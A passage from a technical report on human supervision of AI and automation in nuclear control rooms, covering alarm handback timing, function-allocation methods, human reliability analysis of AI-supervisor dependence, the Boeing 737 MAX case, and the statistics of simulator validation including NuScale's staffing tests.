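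One afternoon, maintenance tests set off a series of alarms, and the AI takes over handling them. Ten minutes later, 24 alarms are still active. The feedwater then fails, the reactor shuts down, and the AI hands the alarms back just as 60 new ones arrive.

An operator has ten minutes from the shutdown to start a pump by hand, which takes four minutes. The operator has to read the active alarms first, at five seconds each. If the AI were still working, it would condense the new alarms into six lines that take ten seconds each to read.

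| Who handles the alarms | Reading old alarms | Reading new alarms | Starting the pump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew throughout | Already read | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| The AI throughout | Already summarised | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The AI, then the crew after the shutdown | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |

Either fixed arrangement meets the deadline, but switching between them misses it by a minute because the operator taking over from the AI has to catch up on what it has been doing. Neither configuration includes that task, so an analyst who examined them separately would approve both and miss the problem.

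The two triggers also conflict. High workload turns the AI filter on and a transient turns it off, but workload is highest during transients. The designers included the second trigger because an AI filter is most likely to mishandle unusual events. A better compromise might be to hand back the alarms with a summary of the old ones. If the summary took 30 seconds to read, the total would fall to nine and a half minutes, which still leaves very little margin.

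Under the existing criteria, a reviewer could raise one objection, that the AI cannot give operators notice of a shutdown it did not foresee. Under NUREG-0700, operators should receive notice of an automatic change in time to override it. But Higgins and colleagues found no criterion for the controls operators would use to override such a change. The reviewer would also have no criterion for judging whether ten alarms a minute is too high or too low.

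A single threshold can also cause trouble in quieter periods. If the AI hands back the alarms whenever the rate drops below ten a minute, and it alternates between nine and eleven, the crew's job will change every minute. Higgins and colleagues describe the same problem with triggers based on operator performance, which could switch every few seconds. Designers can prevent this by having the AI take over the alarms above ten a minute, hand them back below five, and keep each configuration for at least five minutes. The reviewer would again have no standard for judging those numbers.

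During validation, testers have to record who was responsible at each moment before they can count errors, because a crew that doesn't acknowledge an alarm has made an error in one configuration and behaved correctly in the other.

### Three ways to analyse shared work

**Cognitive work analysis** grew out of research by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It starts with what the plant is for and what its physics allows, before anyone decides who does what. Its first stage, work domain analysis, connects purposes such as cooling the fuel to the functions and equipment that can achieve them. In the alarm example, it would show that the crew needs an overall view of heat removal, whoever reads the alarms. Because the method starts from purposes and physics, it is helpful for events that no procedure covers.

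Another part of the method, the decision ladder, traces the steps from noticing a problem through diagnosis to action. People can start partway through these steps. When the AI returns its grouped alarms, the operator receives something close to a diagnosis without having seen the observations behind it. The ladder shows which observations to supply.

This method has the clearest plant application of the three. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, worked with the utility Constellation on a digital upgrade of safety-related controls that changed levels of automation. Workshop participants worked through scenarios, then answered questions based on the decision ladder. The analysts also used questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and usability. Earlier, Hugo, Forester and colleagues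 (2013), in *Draft Function Allocation Framework and Preliminary Technical Basis*, set out to apply work domain analysis to a reference design for an advanced small reactor because they saw no good model for either fixed or changing allocations.

**Coactive design**, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for people working with robots, focuses on interdependence. For each task, the analyst asks who could do it alone, who could help, and what each side would need from the other. Those needs are the ability to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

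For the alarm system, the crew would need to see which alarms the AI had acknowledged, know when it was about to hand them back, and be able to delay the handback. The AI would need a signal that an operator was busy starting a pump. A Fitts-style comparison would miss these needs because it ends once each task is assigned. Kovesdi and colleagues include the approach among emerging methods for nuclear plants, but most experience with it comes from robotics, so an applicant would have little control room evidence to cite.

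**System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, and examines each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. The last step is to look for causes, including a controller's wrong belief about the plant. Applied to the command that returns alarms to the crew, the four checks might find these problems:

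| How the command could be unsafe | In the alarm example |
|---|---|
| Absent when the plant needs it | The AI keeps the alarms after it has started grouping them wrongly |
| Present when it causes harm | The AI returns the alarms to an operator who is already overloaded |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI returns the alarms before it shows the summary |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The transfer ends with some alarms still assigned to the AI |

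The second row describes the mistake in the invented design, which the analyst could find on paper before anyone builds the system. Leveson's group applied STPA to the controls of a steam isolation valve in a pressurised water reactor in 2012, so the method can handle plant equipment, but that valve is a simpler case than a learned system that shares work with a crew.

STPA is probably the best method to start with for a system that changes the division of work, because it examines the change itself. Coactive design gives the display designer more specific requirements. Neither method would reveal that the handback takes 11 minutes when the crew has only 10, so someone would still have to time it.

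### What a reviewer can ask for now

These methods take time and skilled people. For the Constellation upgrade, Kovesdi and colleagues held separate workshops for function allocation and task analysis, and used a control room simulator at Idaho National Laboratory for the task analysis. A developer of a small reactor may find that hard to afford. Kovesdi and colleagues also list weaknesses in existing allocation guidance, including its few real applications in the United States and its focus on entirely new designs.

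The NRC has set no acceptance criteria for the three methods, so even an applicant who pays for the work cannot be sure that it will satisfy the NRC. If one applicant submitted an STPA that covered 20 commands and another submitted one that covered 200, the reviewer would have no agreed way to decide whether either was complete. The older methods have problems too. In its guidance on scaled reviews, the NRC quotes designers of the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, who in 2005 called most methods of function allocation "subjective and prone to error".

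The same guidance says that current methods offer no specific tools for deciding when and how to use new types of automation, and that reviewers lack guidance for evaluating those decisions. For now, the NRC tells reviewers to consider other evidence, such as operating experience and performance tests. A new AI system has little operating experience, so tests would have to provide most of the evidence. The analysis is still worth doing because it identifies which changes to test. A reviewer could start by asking for a list of all configurations, triggers and possible changes between configurations, with a measured time for the most demanding change.

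Dickerson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to compare allocations early in a design, using simplified simulators and large numbers of non-experts. Non-experts can perform control room tasks that depend on skills and rules in much the same way as operators. This could help a designer choose an alarm threshold. It is less suited to the handback after a shutdown, when the operator has to work out what the AI has missed, which takes knowledge of the plant that novices lack.

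The NRC is preparing a research letter, *Function Allocation* (RIL 2026-05), whose subtitle refers to recommendations for guidance. On 27 August 2026, the NRC still listed it without a publication date, and it does not appear to have come out since. Research letters are not regulatory guidance, so reviewers will not have new criteria until the agency adopts the recommendations.

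## Can human reliability analysis measure failures of supervision?

An adaptive system with five configurations can have 20 possible changes between them, and few applicants would have the resources to study every one in depth. Risk analysis helps them choose which to study. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk analysis that identifies possible human failures and estimates their probabilities. It suits actions with a clear start, such as opening a valve when an alarm sounds. Supervising automation often has no clear start, and the supervisor may fail for the same reason as the automation.

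### How an action gets onto the list

Applicants identify important human actions from the accident analysis and the risk assessment. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory surveyed the literature on this process in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* to help the NRC decide how closely to review such actions. They note that the accident analysis can also add actions needed to run the backup systems a plant has in case a single cause disables all its digital controls.

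Risk assessments rank actions by numerical measures. For example, a hypothetical plant might lose its main feedwater once in ten years. The auxiliary pump fails to start automatically once in 1,000 demands, and the operator then fails to start it by hand once in 100 attempts. This sequence would damage the core 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years. If all other accidents add nine core damage events per million years, the total is ten per million years.

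The operator's failure contributes to a tenth of that total, a share known as the Fussell-Vesely value. If the operator always failed, the total would rise to 109 in a million, about 11 times the original figure. This ratio is the risk achievement worth. The manual start deserves attention on either measure.

These measures can rank only the failures that an analyst has put in the model, so "fails to notice that the AI adviser is wrong" has no rank unless someone has included it. Park and colleagues describe a similar weakness in NUREG-1764, the NRC's guide for reviewing changes to human actions. Reviewers who use it could miss actions that are critical to safety but score low, such as reopening a valve after a test. The guide can also be too strict. In a pilot of a fast-track process for low-risk licence changes, it gave far more conservative results than other risk assessments.

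Also, core damage may not be a useful measure for advanced reactors. Under Part 53, the NRC lets applicants use other systematic risk evaluations instead of a probabilistic one, and some of these may not produce the numbers needed for the ranking. Park and colleagues identify these problems but have not yet tested a replacement.

### From a task to a probability

The NRC developed its current method, IDHEAS-ECA, for actions in control rooms and elsewhere in a plant, before, during and after the start of an accident. It has eight steps. The analyst first writes a narrative and timeline of the scenario, then defines the human failure and identifies the critical tasks, which must all succeed for the action to succeed.

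Next, the analyst decides which of five mental functions each task requires: detection, understanding, decision-making, action, and coordination between teams. In the fourth step, the analyst checks 20 factors that can make a failure more likely. Three of them set the starting probability: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, including staffing, training, and the quality of the displays, adjust it.

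The next three steps produce the probability:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the probability that one of the mental functions fails even though there is enough time. Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. In the last step, the analyst examines uncertainty and whether one human failure makes another more likely.

In the earlier feedwater example, the controller masked a weakening pump, then switched itself to manual eight minutes before the reactor shut down. Suppose the operator could have prevented the shutdown by starting a standby pump. The probabilities here are invented, not taken from the NRC's tables.

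| Function | What the operator must do | What makes it harder | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that the controller is in manual | A small mode label | 0.02 |
| Understanding | Realise that the pump is weak | The controller concealed the decline | 0.05 |
| Decision-making | Choose to start the standby pump | An unfamiliar situation | 0.005 |
| Action | Start the pump | Nothing unusual | 0.002 |

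Pc, the chance that at least one of these fails, is 0.076. For Pt, suppose that the time operators take is normally distributed, with a mean of five minutes and a standard deviation of two minutes. About 7% of them would need more than eight minutes, so the overall probability of failure is 0.14.

But if operators typically lose another two minutes waiting for a controller that has already disengaged, the average rises to seven minutes, Pt to 0.31, and the overall probability of failure to 0.36. An analyst who overlooked those two minutes would underestimate that probability by more than half, even if they had assessed the display and the training carefully.

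Carrying out the steps properly takes expertise. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had the language model Claude Opus 4.1 draft an IDHEAS-ECA analysis of a burst steam generator tube. Two experts on the method found missing steps, badly defined failures and terms from other methods in the draft.

### Why supervision is hard to fit

Analysts usually express a human failure probability per demand, meaning each occasion when someone has to act. Monitoring has no obvious occasion of this kind. Suppose an operator checks the feedwater valve every half hour in the first month and once a shift a year later. The failure does not occur at any single moment in that year. An analyst could choose a moment, such as 02:30 on the night the pump weakened, and estimate the chance that the operator looks at the valve then, but that chance would depend mostly on the operator's habits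 over the past year.

IDHEAS-ECA partly allows for this. Its factors include mental fatigue, which covers loss of vigilance during long tasks, and how transparent the plant's systems are to operators. But mental fatigue does not describe an operator who checks less often because the automation has always been right. Trust in automation is not one of the 20 factors, so the analyst has to represent it through another factor and justify the number.

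Supervisors can also do harm by intervening, for example by switching off automation that is working correctly. Wrong actions like this are called errors of commission, while failures to act when action is necessary are called errors of omission. Errors of commission are harder to list because an operator can do the wrong thing in many ways.

Experts interviewed for *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie, 2026), a study for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, described how operators might make an emergency worse by intervening. In some emergencies, it may be safest for operators to do nothing and let the passive safety equipment work. But that equipment may work only once, and replacing it would keep the reactor shut down for longer, so operators may step in to avoid triggering it. If a plant's safety case credits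 no human action, its risk model doesn't need to include failures to act, but it should still include actions that make things worse.

The remaining difficulty is that automation can cause the human failure. In the sensor example, the AI adviser identified the wrong instrument as faulty and cited the drifting sensor's reading as evidence. An estimate of how often operators misdiagnose a drifting sensor without an adviser would be wrong for operators who have just read a confident but incorrect diagnosis.

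### When the AI and its supervisor fail together

Suppose an AI monitor misses a fault on 1 in 100 demands, and a supervisor working alone misses it on 1 in 10. If these failures are independent, the monitor and the supervisor will both miss the fault on 1 in 1,000 demands.

That figure is too low if the AI's silence makes the supervisor less likely to look. An older method, the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), has formulas for failures linked in this way. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses the formula for that level to raise the probability of the second failure. In the table, p is 0.1, the supervisor's probability of missing the fault when working alone.

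| Level of dependence | Formula | Supervisor misses after the AI has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 |

With high dependence, both miss the fault 5.5 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. If the plant has 20 such faults a year, one would get past both of them about every 9 years instead of every 50.

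THERP's formulas were made for human tasks, such as two steps by the same person or a check by a colleague. Applying them to a person and an AI is an assumption, so 0.0055 is not a measured result. Ahn, Heo and colleagues note in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* that most later methods of dependence analysis follow THERP's approach, and that this approach relies on subjective expert judgement even for people.

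The formulas are still useful for showing what an applicant would have to prove. The high-dependence formula gives the same result as supposing that half of the AI's misses have a cause that also defeats the supervisor every time, while in the other half the supervisor does as well as when working alone:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

A reviewer can therefore ask what share of the AI's misses would also mislead the supervisor. That share could be large if both rely on one level sensor, and much smaller if the supervisor regularly checks a second one. The AI might even miss mostly faults that people find obvious. The supervisor would then do better than a figure that assumes independence would suggest, and THERP has no dependence level for that case.

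The NRC's newer dependence guidance does not settle the matter. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) was written for use with IDHEAS-ECA. In its request for public comments on the work, the NRC (2025) described dependence as the effect of one failed human action on later human actions. That description does not cover the effect of an AI's miss, because the miss is not a human action.

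An analyst could avoid the problem by defining the human failure more narrowly, as "the supervisor does not detect the fault when the AI has given no warning". The missing warning then becomes part of the scenario, and the analyst can assess it through factors such as the reliability of information. This is better than choosing a dependence level because the analyst has to describe what the supervisor would see. The analyst still needs evidence about how people behave in that situation.

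### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment for certifying the 737 MAX is a well-documented case of wrongly predicting a supervisor's response. The aircraft had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose by adjusting the trim of the horizontal tail. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a single sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

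The US part of the investigation focused on how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved this design. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four main assumptions about an unintended MCAS activation, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise it and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
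- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, for instance by re-trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. The pilots felt the force on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On a real flight, the same fault would also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

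The fault occurred on three flights:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several movements, then cut off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered two movements, then apparently cut off the electric trim and later restored it | Crashed, killing 157 people |

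The three crews responded differently, and the NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not go straight to the procedure for runaway trim. These flights cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because investigators examined them only after two had crashed. They do show that the simulator tests had measured an easier task than the crews faced.

In HRA terms, Boeing defined the human failure by its effect, a moving tail, and left out the cause, a broken sensor. An analyst who started with the sensor would have had to list everything else it disturbed, and so would have had reason to consider distraction, unreliable information and an unfamiliar scenario. A nuclear applicant could make the same mistake by testing whether operators can take over from a failed AI controller in a simulator where every other display works.

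The FAA's guidance had allowed this approach. In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce unusual control forces. The FAA revised the guide in May 2018, before the first crash, but according to the NTSB the changes only clarified some paragraphs, revised an appendix and improved the format.

After the crashes, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that they included developing sound methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then revising FAA regulations and guidance to require those methods. Manufacturers would also have to limit the harm if pilots did not act as assumed. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the guidance would not change until the FAA acted. Meanwhile, Boeing had developed a software update to add protection to MCAS and was working on new procedures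 and training.

### Errors made before anything goes wrong

The Swedish study also uses the 737 MAX as a warning, but it focuses mainly on people who work on a plant long before an accident. Blackett and colleagues reviewed published research and licensing documents from the UK, the US and Canada. In early 2025 they also interviewed 21 experts from seven countries, who worked for regulators, reactor vendors, plant operators, research organisations and consultancies.

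Human reliability analysis (HRA) divides human errors by when they occur. Latent errors happen before the event and stay hidden, such as leaving a cooling system isolated after a test. Other errors start the event or occur during the response. HRA has traditionally concentrated on the response. In a small modular reactor, automation and passive features are supposed to handle most of the response, so Blackett and colleagues conclude that latent errors will matter more than they do today. The crew may also have fewer chances to notice and correct latent errors.

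This conclusion is based on the plants' designs, not on accident records. Only two commercial small modular reactors were operating when the researchers compiled their data, one in China and one in Russia. The researchers predict a shift toward maintenance and field work, the jobs analysts know least about, and they found little public information about what those staff would do at such plants.

The experts disagreed about how much the operators' work would change. Most expected that operators would mainly monitor automation, but some thought the job would stay much the same because modern plants are already highly automated. Many worried that operators would swing between having too little work and too much, but a few replied that tests and paperwork always keep operators busy. An analyst would need to know which experts are right, because workload affects the probability of failure.

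Estimates of how many reactors one person can handle also differ. Blackett and colleagues cite research by Hartmann and others that suggests three to five reactors in undisturbed operation, one or two during refuelling or start-up, and one during an accident. The reactor company NuScale says three operators can safely run 12 reactors even when workload is high. That averages four reactors each, which fits the research only for undisturbed operation, although the operators could share the work unevenly.

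NuScale says its design needs no operator action for 72 hours after any accident the plant is designed to withstand. Blackett and colleagues interpret such vendor claims to mean only that the safety analysis does not depend on human action. Staff will probably still check that passive systems have started and that cooling pools hold enough water.

A second part of the study, which the researchers planned to finish in autumn 2026, is meant to classify operators' tasks for HRA. The classification should help analysts break "monitor the automation" into specific actions, but it cannot show how often people fail at them.

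### What data would help

Most HRA methods date from a time when control rooms were largely analogue, and Blackett and colleagues found that most models for calculating error probabilities contain no data on complex interactions between people and automation. Park and colleagues likewise warn that data from conventional plants may not apply to advanced reactors. To calibrate a method for supervision, researchers would need to record:

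- every automation failure and handover, including those that crews handled well;
- what the automation showed at the time, and which independent readings the supervisor had;
- how long the automation had worked without a fault;
- the time taken to notice the problem, separately from the time taken to act;
- how often supervisors overrode automation that was right.

The first item matters because estimating a probability requires counting successes as well as failures, and accident reports rarely provide both counts. Simulators can provide both, and the NRC already has a system for recording how crews perform in them, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA). The NRC plans to use these records, along with simulator results from other countries, to update the probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA.

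Records from today's crews will help analysts assess familiar tasks such as diagnosing a leak, but will be less useful for assessing supervision of an AI system that the crews have never used. The Halden experiments described earlier involved licensed operators and extensive automation, but they tested particular designs and did not produce failure rates for AI supervision. Few simulators of small modular reactors exist, and their owners often restrict access to them and to the results.

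Rare failures are also hard to study. If an AI misses 1 fault in 100, researchers would need about 2,000 faults to see 20 misses. Inserting extra misses could make participants trust the AI less, as in the trials of AI advice discussed earlier.

Until better data exist, an applicant can report a range instead of a single number. In the illustrative case, the probability that both the AI and its supervisor miss the fault is 0.001 per demand if they fail independently, and 0.01 if the supervisor never catches what the AI misses. If the plant is safe enough at 0.01, the applicant does not need to prove that the supervisor adds protection against missed faults. If the plant is safe enough only at 0.001, the safety case depends on independence, and the applicant should have to demonstrate it. Harmful interventions need a separate estimate in either case, because a supervisor who overrides a correct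 AI could make the plant less safe than it would be under the AI alone.

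## Can simulator validation show that people can supervise the plant?

An applicant whose safety case depends on supervisors catching what an AI misses will probably try to show in a simulator that they can, and reviewers may have little other evidence. In its aid for reviewers of small modular reactors, the NRC suggests that test results can replace fixed criteria, and that integrated system validation should cover every issue on which there is little guidance. There is little guidance on most of the problems of AI and remote supervision.

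Simulator validation can find design faults that would cause many crews to fail. It is much weaker evidence about uncommon failures, habits that form over months, and faults that nobody thought to simulate.

### How a validation works

Take the validation scenario described earlier, in which a pressurised water reactor loses its main feedwater and the auxiliary pump does not start.

The applicant first has to show that its simulator behaves like the plant. The NRC expects the simulator to include the whole interface, even displays that no scenario requires, because neighbouring controls can affect how people use the ones they need. Lighting and noise should match the real control room, and data should arrive with the same delays. Realistic delays will matter more at an off-site centre than in an ordinary control room.

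The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, so the applicant should use licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, with a realistic mix of ages and experience. The applicant should exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews known to perform well. The tests should cover the smallest permitted shift crew as well as the normal one.

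The applicant writes each scenario in enough detail that every crew faces the same event. The script gives the state of the plant at the start, when each component fails, and what a colleague outside the control room will say on the phone. Each crew works through a similar range of scenarios, in an order that varies so that the easy one does not always come first. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment evens out differences between crews only when there are many crews. Before the real test, the applicant runs a pilot with other participants to find mistakes in the test.

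The applicant also sets a limit for each measure and explains where the limit came from. For the feedwater scenario, the measures might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Measure | Limit | Basis for the limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant behaviour | Water level stays above 25% | Engineering analysis | Pass or fail |
| Main task | Crew starts the pump within 10 minutes | Engineering analysis | Pass or fail |
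| Use of the interface | Crew finds the pump display within 20 seconds | Comparison with an existing control room | Diagnosis |
| Situation awareness | 80% of questions about the plant answered correctly | Expert judgement | Diagnosis |
| Workload | Rating below 60 out of 100 | Results from several earlier plants | Diagnosis |

Testers and participants can both bias the results. A tester who expects the design to work may give a hint without meaning to. Participants may want the design to succeed, try to give the answers the testers seem to want, or work harder because someone is watching. The NRC asks for standard instructions and trained testers, and refers applicants to its 1997 report *Integrated System Validation: Methodology and Review Criteria* (NUREG/CR-6393) for more on these biases.

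If a crew takes 12 minutes to start the pump, it has missed a pass-or-fail limit, and the applicant should resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design. The remedy might be a clearer alarm. The applicant would normally run another crew test with the new alarm, since a crew test revealed the problem.

The applicant should allow a margin of error when interpreting the results, because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test. It also has to explain the statistical and logical grounds for its conclusion. The NRC does not specify how many crews to test or how large the margin should be.

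### Twelve reactors and three operators

The closest precedent in US licensing is NuScale's design, in which one control room serves up to 12 small reactors, or modules. The NRC's general staffing rule requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so a full plant would need 12. NuScale proposed six operators in 2015 and later reduced the number to three. NuScale (2021) published its case for three operators together with the NRC's evaluation.

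NuScale ran a staffing test for each crew size, with a full integrated system validation between them. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) gives the number of crews and scenarios in the integrated validation. NRC staff watched part of the first two tests in person, according to an early version of the *Human Factors Engineering* chapter of the agency's safety evaluation of the design.

| | Six-operator staffing test | Integrated system validation | Three-operator staffing test |
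|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2016 | 2018 | May 2019 |
| Crews | Two | Three | Two |
| Scenarios | Three | 12 | Three |
| What NRC staff watched | One week of two | Two weeks of seven | Video recordings |

#### The six-operator test

Each scenario in the 2016 test had a theme that NuScale expected to produce a high workload. In one, several safety systems failed and the crew had to add water to a module's containment vessel. NuScale's risk assessment allowed about 90 minutes for this action in the worst case. The other themes were an event that disturbed several modules at once and a widespread failure of automation.

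Both crews completed the required tasks in time. In one event the NRC observed, a single module's power rose, and the operators noticed within seconds. However, all the participants had worked for NuScale in some capacity, so they knew the design better than newly hired operators would.

#### The integrated validation

For the integrated validation, NuScale chose people with more varied backgrounds. The final version of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* chapter lists 22 participants: nine formerly licensed commercial operators, eight people who had worked at commercial or Navy reactors without a commercial licence, and five engineers with no operating experience.

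NuScale departed from the NRC's guidance by letting members of the design team serve as observers. It argued that designers know what each feature is supposed to achieve and can recognise when it falls short. To limit bias, NuScale added two independent observers, kept their original notes, and used objective criteria to identify the most serious problems. The NRC accepted this approach. Designers are well placed to see when a feature isn't working as intended, but they are less likely to question whether it was designed to do the right thing.

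No NuScale plant existed, so the company had to check its simulator against engineering analysis and expert knowledge instead of plant records. An error in that analysis could appear in both the safety case and the simulator, and crews using the simulator would not expose it. The simulator room also had two columns that could block an operator's view and would not be in the real control room. The NRC reasonably considered that the columns made the test harder.

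The testers recorded a number of discrepancies, but NRC staff found none with direct safety consequences and saw no significant operating errors result from them.

#### The three-operator test

The smaller crew had one supervisor, who also served as shift manager, and two reactor operators. It had no shift technical advisor, a role the NRC created after Three Mile Island to give crews independent engineering advice. NuScale recruited the participants from the integrated validation based on availability and location. They had already received 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours of simulator training, and now received another four hours in the classroom and 30 in the simulator.

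The scenarios were new, and only three of their 20 events had appeared in the latest simulator training:

- In one scenario, a module lost coolant and its fuel began to fail. The testers had arranged that nothing the crew did could prevent this.
- In another, a module suffered a severe event at low power or during shutdown while further events occurred on a second module.
- In the remaining scenario, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to work through the shutdown procedure for each one.

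The crews completed every task that had a time limit. In one trial, a crew left an administrative task unfinished because a module needed attention, which the NRC considered sensible. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 18 for the supervisors and 21 and 13 for the two operator positions. The highest rating was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario that the crew could not win. Situation awareness scores ranged from 90% to 100%.

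In May 2021 the NRC concluded, subject to conditions, that three operators were enough and that the plant did not need a shift technical advisor. The accident analysis may not rely on any operator action, and the plant may have only two important human actions, both easy to recognise and simple enough for one person to complete from the control room. The plant must also keep the displays that helped the crews, and its owner must reassess the staffing if control room operators take on duties such as directing refuelling or fighting fires.

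#### How far the precedent reaches

These conditions are the strongest part of the NRC's decision because they allow the small crew only at a plant that needs little operator action. The test results alone would be weak evidence, since they come from two three-person crews. Nearly perfect awareness scores may mean that the crews understood the plant very well or that the questions were too easy to reveal a difference.

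All three operators were also in the control room throughout every trial, although the staffing plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that the crew would have ample time to act. The NRC agreed that two operators could carry out both important actions.

A company planning an off-site centre could use NuScale's method but could not rely on its result, because NuScale's operators work beside each other at the plant, with colleagues on site to handle equipment and emergency calls. The hypothetical microreactor's operators would have no permanent colleagues on site and would depend on a data link.

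### How much can eight crews prove?

Suppose eight crews attempt the feedwater scenario and all of them succeed. If each crew independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that all eight succeed is (1 − p)⁸. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely. For n crews, it is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With eight crews, the bound is about 31%. The test cannot rule out a failure rate that high, though the true rate may be lower. With two crews, as in each scenario of NuScale's staffing tests, the bound is 78%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 crews without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

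The same arithmetic shows how likely a test is to reveal a flaw by making at least one crew fail:

| Share of crews that the flaw would defeat | Two crews | Eight crews | 59 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 14% | 26% | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 45% |

The 14% row matches the estimate in the earlier reliability analysis of the operator with the weakening feedwater pump. At that failure rate, all eight crews would pass the scenario 30% of the time, and the applicant could then report a perfect result for a design with which one crew in seven fails.

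A defender of validation would reply that its purpose is to find out whether the design works, not to estimate a rare failure rate. It also uses many scenarios and several measures rather than a single count of passes and failures. This is a good reply for flaws that affect many crews. If a badly placed label misleads half of all crews, a test with eight crews will almost certainly expose it, and workload ratings or observers' notes may reveal it even if every crew recovers in time.

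Measured times also contain more information than a count of passes. Suppose the eight crews take six minutes on average to start the pump, with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times follow a normal distribution, a standard formula for eight crews adds 3.19 standard deviations to the average. The applicant can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of crews would finish within 9.2 minutes, inside the 10-minute limit. The applicant would need 59 crews to reach the same conclusion by counting only passes.

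The weak point is the assumption that crew times are normally distributed. Crews that recognise the fault may differ by a minute or two, but a crew that believes a wrong diagnosis may not start the pump at all. If one crew in ten makes that mistake, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight crews tested will make it, and their times will then show no sign of the problem.

Running more scenarios does not solve this problem either, because the AI's first serious mistake can surprise each crew only once. Eight crews therefore provide eight observations of that surprise, however many scenarios they complete.

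The reply also fails if the applicant uses the validation to support an estimate of how often operators fail. The NRC expects validation to check the risk assessment's assumptions about important human actions, including how crews diagnose a fault. Testing eight crews can show such an assumption is wrong, but it cannot confirm that operators fail only once in 100 attempts.

### What even a large test would miss

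#### Crews expect trouble

Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong because tests are designed to make them respond. They therefore check the displays more often than they would on an ordinary shift and are quicker to believe a strange reading. Before the three-operator test, NuScale also went through a list of timed actions it assumed operators would take. Operators at a real plant would learn such a list too, so this didn't make the test unfair. But it means the results are better evidence of how quickly crews carry out a known action than of whether they notice that an unlisted one is needed.

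#### Months of quiet do not fit into an afternoon

The NRC's sample of conditions includes a sudden rise in workload after a period with few signals and, where possible, fatigue. A simulator test can reproduce some of these conditions with an hour of calm before an alarm, but it can't reproduce a habit that takes a year to form.

NuScale chose scenarios for their high workload, yet one of the reactor oper
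positions had an average workload rating of only 13 out of 100. On an ordinary night, the person in that position could have almost nothing to do, and the staffing tests were not designed to show how well someone monitors 12 reactors in that state.

#### Designers script the failures they can imagine

NuScale began choosing events for the three-operator test by having a computer draw tasks at random from a list of high-workload tasks. This stopped the designers from picking their favourites. But the list came from their own task analysis, so the draw could not include any task the analysis had missed.

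Learned systems make this limit more serious because their errors can come from combinations of readings that look ordinary to an engineer. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX had a similar gap, since they did not include a faulty sensor.

### Better tests for supervisors

#### Sessions without a fault

An applicant can make failures less predictable by including sessions where nothing goes wrong. If half the sessions are quiet, a crew can no longer assume that every odd reading is the start of the test. Quiet sessions also show how often supervisors interfere with automation that is working properly.

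Some sessions should be long, because an eight-hour night shift with a fault in the sixth hour would come closer to real monitoring than a one-hour scenario. Running one such shift with each of eight crews would take 64 simulator hours. It would still show only the effects of one dull night, so the applicant should state as a limitation that the test cannot detect habits that take months to form.

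#### Wrong advice from the AI

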